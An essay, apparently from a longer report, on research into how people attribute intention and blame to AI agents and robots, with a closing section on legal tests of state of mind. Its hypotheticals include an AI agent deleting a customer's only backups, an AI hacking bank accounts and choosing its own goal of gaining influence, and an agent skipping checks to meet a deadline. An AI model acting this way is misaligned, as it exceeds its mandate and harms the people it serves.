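Most people who hear that an AI agent destroyed a customer's backups will judge intuitively whether it meant to. In *The folk concept of intentionality* (1997), Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe studied the everyday concept behind such judgments and found that it has five parts. People consider an action intentional if the person wants an outcome, believes the action will lead to it, intends to act, is aware of what they are doing while they do it, and has the skill to succeed. A beginner who aims a dart at the bullseye and hits it meets every condition except skill, so people hesitate to call the hit intentional.

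By this standard, an agent that knowingly deletes the only copy does not ruin the customer intentionally, because it never wanted that outcome. The formal tests of intention give the same result. But when Knobe returned to the subject a few years later, he found that ordinary people often consider this kind of harm intentional.

### The chairman who did not care

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a vignette, a very short story followed by questions. A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Some participants read this version, and the rest read one in which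 "help" replaced "harm" throughout. Of those who read the "harm" version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read the "help" version said he had not helped it intentionally.

The asymmetry is odd because the two chairmen have the same aim, foresight and indifference. Psychologists call it the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. When his order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, but when it took them out of danger, 70% said he had not moved them out intentionally. Knobe concluded that he and Malle had been too hasty in claiming that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about.

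The finding has held up very well. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found a bigger gap between harm and help than nearly all earlier studies. Of those who read the harm version, 90.5% called the harm intentional, and of those who read the help version, 92.5% said the help was not. The gap was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among natives, and about 11 points larger among managers than among other respondents. Personality made no difference. These group comparisons were exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons, so they are leads for other researchers to check.

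### Rival explanations

Knobe suggested that people see a side effect as intentional because they blame someone for it. On a scale from 0 to 6, his participants gave the harmful characters 4.8 for blame and the helpful ones only 1.4 for praise, and the more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional. If blame does lead people to see intention, that would be a problem for anyone who uses intention to decide how much blame is due. But the correlation could equally arise because people blame what they already consider intentional. The German respondents who denied that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally still blamed him, giving an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6.

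Other researchers think that people are responding to something about the chairman's mind. As Schmidt-Petri and colleagues describe this view, respondents' further beliefs about his attitudes explain their answers, without any change in what "intentionally" means. Uttich and Lombrozo, whose work the survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises, make a related argument that people's answers depend on whether somebody breaks a norm, which need not be a moral one. Companies are supposed to avoid harming the environment, so a chairman who goes ahead anyway reveals much more about himself than one who happens to do good while making money.

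Malle has disputed that there is much to explain. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010), which he wrote with Steve Guglielmo, reports six studies in which judgements of intention followed what the agent wanted. When people could choose among several descriptions, they rarely called bad side effects intentional, because they distinguish harming something knowingly from harming it intentionally. The German survey offered only "yes" and "no", so some of the 90.5% may have said "yes" because they could not answer "knowingly". The difference matters in law, which distinguishes knowledge from purpose.

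Researchers also dispute the role of emotion. According to *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, emotion leads people to see bad effects as intentional, while a separate judgement about what is statistically normal leads them to deny that good effects are intentional. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports that emotion does not explain morality's influence on these judgements. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues suspect that the search for one true explanation is a mistake, because some people don't show the effect and its strength varies between groups.

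Avoiding the word "intentionally" in the question may not help. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* lists studies in which people were also more likely to say that the harmful chairman "knew" about the outcome, "decided to" bring it about or was "in favor of" it. The vice-president tells both chairmen what will happen, so neither seems to know more than the other. Somebody investigating an AI agent might credit it with more knowledge after a disaster than if the same action had turned out well.

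### Putting a robot in the story

Kegel and Ghanem tested the side-effect effect on machines in *You Did That on Purpose!* (2024). They compared a human with an android, a robot built to look like a real person, and a humanoid robot, which has a roughly human shape but is plainly a machine. The effect appeared for the human and the android but not for the humanoid. Kegel and Ghanem conclude that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like. None of the existing explanations they tested could account for the android result.

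If only looks mattered, people should show little or no side-effect effect for an AI agent on a company's servers, because it has no face. But fluent conversation might well make software seem human, as skin does for an android.

The wording of a story also affects how people judge a robot's actions, and may matter more than the robot's appearance. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments with robots and humans. When the stories described the character's mental states, participants held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones but rated both as equally intentional. For the human, both ratings were higher when the consequences were bad. When the researchers removed the descriptions of mental states and clarified the question about responsibility, participants rated good consequences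 as more intentional than bad ones for both robots and humans. The researchers suggest that people default to charitable explanations when nothing in a story points to a guilty mind.

That reversal counts against the idea that a bad outcome is enough to make people see intention. Knobe's chairman says he doesn't care, and that statement may explain much of why people call the harm intentional. The same could be true of AI agents. Suppose one newspaper reports only that the backup agent deleted a folder and a customer lost everything, while another quotes a line from the agent's chain of thought that dismisses the customer's data as unimportant. The second paper's readers will probably judge the agent more harshly, because they have read something much closer to the chairman's statement.

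### A robot that knows the risk

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked participants about knowledge and desire separately. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. Then either a dry season leaves many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody falls ill. The story had 12 versions, and 513 people in the United States each read one.

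Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statements that Jarvis "knew" he would pollute the groundwater and that he "wanted" to. Overall, the kind of agent made no significant difference to either rating. Participants were somewhat more willing to say that Jarvis wanted the pollution when he knew about it, but even then the average rating was below the midpoint. They inferred desire from knowledge about as much for a robot as for a farm worker.

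Stuart and Kneer had not expected this result. In a preprint, they had predicted that participants would blame the robot least and would be more likely to say that it didn't "really" know. The preprint's questionnaire also included a question about whether Jarvis polluted the groundwater "intentionally". The published article doesn't list this question, so the study is better evidence about knowledge than about the side-effect effect.

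Unexpectedly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, and suggest that when people are hurt, observers want to hold a human responsible and so play down the machine's guilt. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the effect is weak. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078), with about 43 people reading each version.

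Kneer and Stuart's next experiment in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* is another reason for caution. They gave 347 people a similar story in which Jarvis was always a robot and was aware of a 20% chance that the fertilizer would pollute the groundwater. Whether anyone fell ill made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the robot.

That experiment mainly tested how sophisticated a robot has to be before people call it reckless. The simplest Jarvis had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but none for pollution or human health. A more advanced one also had those concepts, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking, which psychologists call theory of mind. The most advanced also had something like emotions. Participants did not accept that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk. They did accept that the other two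 knew, and having emotions made no further difference.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that theory of mind is the threshold. Their design can't quite support this, because the robot that gained theory of mind also gained the concept of human health, and an agent without that concept could hardly know it was endangering anyone's health. For the backup agent, it would be more useful to look for the relevant concept than for theory of mind. An agent that handled the folder only as a number of gigabytes resembles the simplest Jarvis, even if the inventory it opened contained the customer's name.

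The fertilizer experiments also seem to conflict with a well-known claim from *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). César Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to humans and machines in dozens of matched scenarios and concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In the fertilizer experiments, what the robot Jarvis knew had a large effect on how much people blamed it, while a worse outcome did not increase the blame. The results may differ because the fertilizer story tells readers outright what the robot knows. Readers who have to guess at a machine's state of mind may judge it by what they can see, which is usually the damage.

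Ayad and Plaks (2025), in *Attributions of intent and moral responsibility to AI agents*, varied the AI agent's intent instead of measuring it. Their first study tested how an agent's level of intentionality and its social and psychological features affected people's judgements when it did something wrong. People seemed to judge an agent more leniently if it was embedded in a human social network. Three further studies, which Ayad (2024) describes in a note on the data, looked at two possible reasons: whether people saw the agent's mind as distinct from its programmers' minds, and whether they thought it had free will.

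### Reading about an attack and watching one

The harm in the chairman and fertilizer stories is a side effect, but Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, studied robots that attack someone. In their first experiment, 125 people read about an elderly man who trips while a caregiver robot either attacks him or fails to support him. Participants rated the robot's behaviour from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional). The attack scored only 2.86, not significantly more than the 2.40 for failing to help, although participants considered the attack far more wrong.

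The results were different when people saw pictures. In a second experiment with 112 people, an image of a robot attacking the man with a club scored 5.89, compared with 4.71 for a robot reaching out to him. In a third, 129 people watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked the man over or ran to help him. The kick scored 6.30 and the help 4.52, with no significant difference between the robot and the human.

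The three experiments used different participants and somewhat different events, so the medium may not be the only cause of the increase. If the medium is a large part of the cause, people may be slower to see intent in AI agents than in robots, because an agent's attack on a computer system leaves a log rather than a film.

Swiderska and Küster found that participants attributed less of a mind to robots that attacked on purpose than to benevolent or merely clumsy ones, though the mental capacities they rated lower varied between the experiments. They compare this to the way people dehumanise cruel humans. But *Seeing the mind of robots* (Kuster and Swiderska, 2020) reports a similar experiment with 253 people in which good or bad intentions had no effect on perceived mind, so the pattern is not well established. Still, the animation shows that people can rate a machine's act as highly intentional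 while attributing less of a mind to it.

### Agents that choose their own means

Nearly all of these machines are robots that do farm work or look after the elderly. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story much closer to current worries about AI agents. A user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking bank accounts, which makes the hacking a means rather than a side effect. Fifty participants rated how far each party could have foreseen the financial losses, from 0 to 100, and gave the AI 67.9 and the user 38.1. About a quarter of their written explanations mentioned intent or foresight.

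A second study varied who chose the means. Participants rated the AI's foresight at 51.9 when the user explicitly told it to hack the accounts and at 68.9 when it chose hacking on its own. The rating was almost the same, at 69.3, when the AI also chose its own goal of gaining money for influence over society. The AI does the same thing to the same accounts each time, so one could read the lower score as another case of people adjusting their view of what an agent knew to fit how much they blame it. A more charitable reading is that a system has to consider the results of a plan it thinks up, but might not when it follows orders. The difference between following orders and choosing the means did not reappear in a later study that added the AI's developer to the story.

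When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, participants rated the human's foresight at about 76 when the human was following orders and about 80 when choosing to hack. People apparently expect a human to foresee the outcome even when someone else made the plan. In another version, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Participants attributed no more foresight to the model than to the tool, although any foresight would have to come from the planning.

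None of these studies asked participants whether the AI intended the theft. Carro and Lagnado infer that intention shaped the answers, but they acknowledge that the AI's intention may be ambiguous, since an AI told to hack a bank might be aware that somebody is testing it. Investigators of real incidents have faced the same ambiguity.

How people regard an AI agent also depends on things unrelated to the incident. Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, found that these portrayals affect which mental capacities people attribute to language models. People may also underrate an agent's instructions as a cause of what it does, even though a single line in the prompt can change its behaviour. This would be an example of correspondence bias, the habit of explaining behaviour by someone's character when the situation would explain it. *Does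 the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* reports that people made this kind of inference more strongly and more confidently about a robot than about a human.

Language models can also be the observers, because developers use them to read and grade other models' transcripts. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tests models for the side-effect effect before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The raw models rated good and bad side effects as about equally intentional. Fine-tuning strengthened the effect in every model tested. Automated graders may therefore share this human tendency, so developers have reason to test for it.

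### What a vignette leaves out

A vignette lets a researcher change one fact and keep everything else the same, which isn't possible with a real incident. The studies above can therefore show that swapping "harm" for "help", or giving a robot the concept of human health, changes what people say. But they can't test whether people are right, because Jarvis exists only in a vignette and has no internal workings to compare with their ratings.

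In vignette studies, researchers also tell participants what the agent knew, which is what investigators find hardest to establish after a real incident. The fertilizer story, for example, includes the sentence "Jarvis knows this". Someone who can easily distinguish knowing robots from ignorant ones on a questionnaire may be very poor at judging whether a real agent that deleted backups did so knowingly.

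How an experiment describes the machine can also influence people's answers. Kneer and Stuart raised this concern about their own earlier work, where the wording suggested something close to human agency. It was one reason they compared robots of different sophistication. Few people would describe a file-management agent as a robot that "can make its own decisions" unless they were already inclined to believe it could.

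### Whether people mean it literally

People say that a car "doesn't want to start" without believing that cars have desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals because that is the easiest way to predict it. If participants were only taking this stance toward Jarvis, their ratings would be weak evidence about whether they thought the robot had a guilty mind.

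Stuart and Kneer tested whether people were speaking metaphorically when they said the robot knew something. After the main questions, they showed participants the story again with four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. They reasoned that people who had been speaking metaphorically would switch to the more cautious wordings for the robot. But the pattern of agreement across the four statements was not significantly different for the robot, the company and the human, and Stuart and Kneer concluded that people really do ascribe knowledge to robots.

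The test is clever, but it has two weaknesses. First, participants rated each statement separately rather than choosing between them. Since anyone who knows something also has information about it, a person could agree with all four statements without revealing which they thought was strictly true. Second, the robot was in a story. Readers will agree that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, in the ordinary sense of "lived", without thinking that he existed. They can likewise accept that a fictional robot literally knows something and remain undecided about real robots.

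In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, Datteri (2025) describes several positions an ordinary person might hold on whether a robot has mental states. A realist thinks the robot actually has the mental state, a fictionalist talks as though it did, as a kind of pretence, and an agnostic takes no view. All of them could give the same answer on a questionnaire. Kneer and Stuart's second experiment suggests that participants weren't just repeating what the story told them, because they did not credit the simplest robot with knowing about the danger to health, even though the story made it aware of the risk of pollution. They must have had some idea of what knowledge requires, whether or not they thought any real machine could have knowledge.

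People are less willing to attribute a mind to a machine when asked directly. Koban and Banks, who reanalysed six studies with 967 participants, distinguish rating a robot's mental capacities from stating outright that it has a mind. Stuart and Kneer describe an earlier study by Jaime Banks in which participants attributed mental states to robots and humans equally when they behaved alike, yet about 60% said that a particular robot had no mind. In *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022), people explained their judgements of real-world wrongs in their own words. They often described the AI as programmed, and therefore as not having acted intentionally.

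These answers may conflict less than they seem to. Many people would say both that a chess program knows how the knight moves and that it only does what its programmers made it do. They could likewise say that the backup agent knew the folder held the only copy but did not delete the customer's data on purpose.

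## Experiments on how blame is divided between machines and people

If an AI agent destroys a customer's only backups, the customer could blame the agent, the engineer who gave it the task, the storage company or the developer of the model. How much they blame the agent probably depends on what kind of mind they think it has. Psychologists call this judgement about minds *mind perception* and usually measure it on two dimensions, *agency* (the capacity to plan and act) and *experience* (the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear or pleasure). Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022), in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, summarise research in which people saw infants as high in experience and low in agency, God as the reverse, and adult humans as high in both. People tend to rate robots as moderate in agency and low in experience.

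A common theory links agency to responsibility for doing wrong, and experience to the possibility of being wronged. If so, people who think the backup agent can plan should blame it more, while people who think it has feelings should mainly be more reluctant to mistreat it. Some experiments support this, but in others blame depended on the feelings people attributed to the machine.

### How much of a mind people see in current AI

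In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 AI and non-AI entities. On average, they rated AIs as having more agency than inanimate objects but less than ants, and they thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Yet they considered a Tesla Full Self-Driving car, the highest-rated AI, as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. People can apparently hold a machine responsible without thinking it has much of a mind.

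These averages don't show how many people credit AI with intentions, because an average can be low even if a minority are quite sure that AI has them. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked about intentions more directly by having participants rate how far an AI was aware of what was happening, could plan, and could "make intentional decisions". When the AI had no name or personality, the combined score averaged 2.9 in one experiment and 2.8 in another, on a scale from 1 to 7. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the scores are a poor guide to opinion in 2026.

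### Changing the description of a machine

Experimenters can change how much of a mind people see in a machine by changing a few words in its description. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, used this method to investigate Hidalgo's earlier finding that people judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by outcomes. Their 625 participants read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines, each combining high or low agency with high or low experience. Participants then read nine scenarios, such as Alice unknowingly digging through a grave with an excavator, and rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each action was.

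Zhang and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how people get from harm (*H*) and intention (*I*) to wrongness (*W*), with each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- High-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI
- Low-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

For an accident with the worst possible harm (*H* = 1, *I* = 0), the predicted wrongness is 0.37 for the human, 0.41 for the high-agency machine and 0.58 for the low-agency machine. If the same harm is fully intentional (*H* = 1, *I* = 1), the figures are 0.96, 0.95 and 0.80. So more agency makes people more lenient about a machine's accidents and harsher about its intentional harm, and in both cases they judge it more like a human. A customer who thinks of the backup agent as a simple tool might therefore be less forgiving of an accident than one who thinks it can plan.

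Experience does not appear in the equations because none of its effects were significant in both of the statistical models that Zhang and colleagues tried. But one effect was significant in one model, so the evidence that experience does not matter is weaker than the evidence that agency does. Participants also rated only how wrong the action was, and an agent can act wrongly without deserving much blame.

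Dawtry and Callan (*Hazardous machinery*, 2023) did ask about blame, and they changed even less of the description. They wrote 24 accident scenarios, including one in which a metal rod moving along a production line impales a car worker in the shoulder. Each accident involved either "an autonomous robot" or "a machine", with everything else the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 145 participants in the first study rated the robots 0.27 higher than the machines for agency and 0.29 higher for blame. The differences were similar in a second study with 143 people, who also rated experience. Participants attributed almost no experience to either robots or machines, so experience could not explain why they blamed the robots more.

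The two labels could describe the same device, so the extra blame came from what people associate with the phrase "autonomous robot". Participants in the first study blamed the human manager responsible for safety equally under both labels. In a third study, 282 people read about a military raid in which a robot's gunfire fatally wounded a girl. They blamed a robot with more sophisticated sensors and less human oversight more than a simpler one (3.5 against 3.0), but the officer and the robot's operator got about the same blame in both versions, and much more than either robot.

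Calling a robot autonomous can also give people the relevant information that nobody else was controlling it. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes a study in which 164 people read about workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. They usually blamed the human if they learned that the human was operating the robot, and blamed the robot only if they believed it was autonomous. Dawtry and Callan's results are more troubling because their participants learned nothing about who controlled the machine at the time.

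### Whether feelings matter for blame

Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's experiments suggest the opposite. Their participants read about George, a factory robot, and Lucy, who maintains the machines. In the first experiment, with 276 people, George crushes Lucy's head and kills her. One group read that George had learned he could work faster without Lucy's interference and hit her intentionally. Another read that he had malfunctioned and failed to recognise her. Participants blamed George more in the intentional version (4.4 against 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 7) and attributed more agency and experience to him.

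Sullivan and Fosso Wamba then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third factor. Perceived experience accounted for part of the difference in blame, while perceived agency did not. They got the same result from 186 people who read that George had only cut Lucy's finger. In a third experiment, with 151 people, George disobeyed Lucy and cost the company a fifth of its quarterly profit. Participants still blamed him more if he did it intentionally, but they did not attribute significantly more experience or agency to him, so these perceptions could not account for the difference in blame.

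Joo's results partly agree with these. In a first study, 180 people read about AI systems doing wrong, for example by labelling photos of Black people as gorillas, and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived experience was associated with 4.1 percentage points more responsibility for the AI, and each extra point of perceived agency with 1.0. Two further experiments changed how people saw the AI's mind. In one, an AI that distributed COVID-19 vaccines unfairly was described either as an unnamed program or as "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog. Participants blamed Tay more, by about 0.7 on a seven-point scale, but they also rated Tay higher on both agency and experience, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

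At least part of the clash comes from the stories. Dawtry and Callan's participants saw almost no experience in any of the machines, so experience can't explain why they blamed one machine more than another. Dawtry and Callan say that experience might matter in settings where it does vary. In George's story, ratings of agency may have varied too little for the analysis to detect a link with blame. Every participant read that he could recognise faces, take commands and learn, and the agency questions covered closely related abilities such as recognising someone, reasoning and communicating. Even participants who read about the malfunction rated his agency 4.8 out of 7.

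The scales also divide the mind differently. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba count "being conscious" as experience, while Joo counts being aware of what is happening as agency. Someone who thinks George was conscious of what he was doing to Lucy would therefore give him a higher experience score, even though that belief is more about his knowledge than his feelings. Readers of the fatal intentional version also read that it was "unclear whether George feels remorse", which gives them a reason to think about his feelings. The accidental version didn't include that sentence. The sentence can't be the whole explanation, though, because the cut-finger story also left it out and produced the same pattern.

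A mediation analysis can't establish which came first, either. Participants who already blamed George might have decided afterwards that he must have feelings, since punishing something that feels nothing seems pointless. To settle this, researchers would need to vary agency and experience separately and then ask about blame, which none of these experiments did. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) comes close, with experiments on perceived autonomy and perceived sentience in which sentience changed people's reactions more on average. But these reactions include views on how people should treat an AI, how threatened participants felt and whether they supported bans, which are different from blame for a particular harm.

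On balance, the evidence that agency raises blame is better than the evidence that experience does, because Dawtry and Callan changed only a label and measured blame directly. Experience may add to blame once people think a machine acted deliberately.

### What the machine looks like

Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016) investigated whether a picture of a robot is enough to change how people blame it. Participants read about a runaway train in a coal mine that would kill four miners unless a repairman, a repair robot or an AI diverted it towards one. The robot's description was the same for everyone, but some participants saw a drawing of a mechanical robot and others a drawing of a humanoid one.

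Participants in the first experiment blamed the repairman more for diverting the train (48 on a scale from 0 to 100) than for doing nothing (28). They blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for doing nothing (31) than for diverting the train (24). They judged the humanoid robot more like the repairman, blaming it about 10 points more for diverting the train than for doing nothing. People may expect a mechanical-looking robot to save the larger number of people.

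The effect is fragile. The direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and the pattern disappeared when the story emphasised the single miner who would die. A second experiment, with 941 people, did not replicate it. The pattern reappeared in a third, with 423 people, although the difference between the repairman and the mechanical robot was only marginal (p = 0.08). In all three experiments, people blamed the AI, which had no robot body, in roughly the same pattern as the repairman. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people had no clear picture of an AI and relied on general ideas of right and wrong. If that also applies to software agents, illustrating a news story about one with a drawing of a robot could change how readers judge it, because the drawing supplies the picture they lack.

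In each experiment, between 23% and 36% of participants explicitly rejected artificial agents as targets of blame when they explained their answers, and these participants often set the blame scale to zero. A machine's average blame score can therefore combine moderate blame from most participants with zeros from those who don't think it can be blamed.

### Sharing blame with the user and the developer

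In their bank-hacking experiments, Carro and Lagnado also asked participants to rate each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, participants blamed the AI more than the user (74 against 50). When the user told the AI to hack, they blamed the user far more than the AI (87 against 47). They did not blame the AI any more when it also chose its own goal.

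The table compares these averages with the ones from the version in which the human and the AI swapped roles.

| Instruction | Who is rated | Human instructs, AI hacks | AI instructs, human hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Make money by hacking" | Instructor | 87 | 57 |
| "Make money by hacking" | Hacker | 47 | 87 |
| "Make money" | Instructor | 50 | 26 |
| "Make money" | Hacker | 74 | 94 |

In every row, participants blamed the human more than the AI for the same part in the theft and considered the human more of a cause. This fits Stuart and Kneer's finding that people blame a robot less than a human for the same decision. But whether a party did the hacking can matter more than whether that party was a human or a machine. When the instruction was only to make money, participants put most of the blame on the hacker in both versions.

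Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse, which would explain why an AI that follows an order to hack gets much less blame than a human who does the same. It is harder to explain why participants also blamed the AI less for *giving* the order, since nobody was controlling it at that point.

Another study added the AI's developer, who had either ignored a security test showing that the system could attack banks or never run one. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both cases. Mentioning the developer lowered their ratings of the user, significantly when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. The user in that version had also left the system unsupervised, which should have made the user look worse. Describing the AI as a language model plus a separate tool similarly lowered the user's blame, from 50 to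 28, though the user had given the same instruction.

Participants rated each party separately, so they did not have to lower one party's score when another appeared. Two of Joo's three studies did force a trade-off, and in those, people who saw more of a mind in the AI gave the company a smaller share of the responsibility. In the experiment with Tay, participants could rate each party freely, and the company's blame did not fall. Joo calls the shift scapegoating but urges caution because the result depended on how the studies measured blame. The statistical evidence is also weak in the later of the two studies that found the shift, where one-tailed tests were only just significant (p = 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company). Even a humanised AI got less of the responsibility than the company did.

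In Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's experiments, participants blamed the developers most, then the company, then the machine, George, whether or not George acted intentionally. When the victim, Lucy, died, George's intention made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the humans. When she only cut her finger, they blamed the developers and the company more if George had acted intentionally. So people who see intent in a machine don't necessarily blame its makers less, and may blame them more.

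Harm can also make people connect a machine more closely with its maker. In *The Moral Standing of Created Agents* (2026), Stonehouse and Friedman ran seven experiments with 2,499 people. In every experiment, participants more often judged that a created agent belonged to its inventor when it had done harm than when it had done good. In the last experiment, these judgements did not align strongly with views about what rights anyone had over the agent, which suggests that participants did not mean ownership in the usual sense. Stonehouse and Friedman had predicted the result on the theory that people sometimes use ownership to express moral responsibility, so saying "that's your robot" may partly be a way of blaming the inventor.

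### Cues that change blame but not the decision

Several of these cues give people no information about what the agent knew or why it acted. Calling the agent an autonomous robot, or giving it a name and a dog, makes people blame it more, and a humanoid picture may change which of its choices they blame. Mentioning the developer or listing the system's components makes people blame the user less. The developer's negligence is a good reason to blame the developer, but it doesn't make the user's conduct better.

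The cues about the machine have fairly small effects. The robot label added about 0.3 points of blame on a seven-point scale and Tay's personality about 0.7, while telling people that George had acted intentionally added between 1.2 and 2.3. The stories differ too much for an exact comparison, but people seem to respond more to what they believe about an agent's intent than to how it is presented. After a real incident, however, nobody can tell them what the intent was, so presentation may matter more than it does in these experiments.

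## Whose state of mind courts examine when software causes harm

Courts infer a defendant's state of mind from evidence, using several methods developed for people. In cases about software, they have applied these methods to programmers, drivers and companies. No court appears to have found that an AI system intended anything.

### How courts prove what somebody was thinking

Without a confession, a court infers knowledge or intent from the person's conduct and the circumstances. Just Security compares two American prosecutions where the details of the conduct mattered greatly. In 2018 the Justice Department charged people who ran Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution, with offences that required an intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Employees had removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past the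 site's own moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty and three more were convicted at trial. In an earlier case, prosecutors accused FedEx of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial.

If a business knows about a customer's crime and carries on as usual, that is weak evidence that it wants the crime to succeed. Doing work that only a criminal would need is much stronger evidence. Bratman's marks of intention rest on similar reasoning, but courts treat a pattern of conduct as evidence of a state of mind, not as a substitute for one. To reason this way about an AI agent, a court would first have to accept that the agent had a state of mind.

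The English rule about virtual certainty, which applies to a man who bombs a plane for the insurance money, comes from *R v Woollin* (1998). A man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill the child. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the jury could find intent only if it was sure that death or serious injury had been virtually certain and that he had realized this. The trial judge had instead used the phrase "substantial risk", which is closer to recklessness, so the Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

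The first half of the *Woollin* test is how likely the harm was, which an investigator can check without knowing anything about the defendant's mind. The second half is whether the defendant understood the danger. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003) that the test is a rule of evidence, not a definition of intent, so a jury that is sure of both halves may find intent but doesn't have to.

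Wilful blindness also has an observable part and a mental part. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, using a sample bought in Hong Kong that carried no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court found enough evidence of both, partly because the company's president was an inventor who knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack American patent markings.

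If the backup agent never opened the inventory, investigators might rerun it and find that it reads the inventory before deleting small folders and skips it only for the one folder big enough that deleting it would meet the deadline. That would be good evidence of avoidance, based entirely on conduct. It would be weaker evidence that the agent believed the folder probably held the only copy, since training might have left it with a habit of skipping checks when time is short.

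Only objective standards require no mind. A person has *constructive knowledge* of a fact if a reasonable person in their position would have known it. In negligence, a court compares a person's conduct with what a reasonable person would do. Some scholars have proposed applying such standards to a machine's conduct, which a court could do without deciding whether the machine believes anything.

### How a company comes to know something

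Companies have no minds, so courts attribute employees' states of mind to the company. Under American federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A legal commentary on Mondaq quotes a 2009 appeals court ruling that corporate guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".

Courts find it easier to combine employees' knowledge and attribute it to a company than to do the same with intent. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for a smaller sum, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. An appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. English courts have traditionally been more reluctant to attribute employees' states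 of mind to a company. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a supermarket manager was too junior for his failings to count as the company's own. A 2023 statute widened the rule for economic crimes to cover senior managers.

At the storage company, one employee might know that the agent deletes the largest folders first, and another might know that the customer's folder has no other copy. An American court might combine what the two employees know. But if the two facts came together only in the agent's chain of thought, which nobody read, it is unclear whether the rule applies, because it is about combining the knowledge of employees.

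### A programmer's knowledge

*Quoine v B2C2*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020, is the leading decision on what a program's owner "knew". B2C2 traded cryptocurrency on Quoine's platform using software written by its director, Mr Boonen. He programmed it to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each if the platform's list of orders became empty or unusually thin. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems thinned the list. The platform then automatically closed two customers' positions and bought ether for them at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

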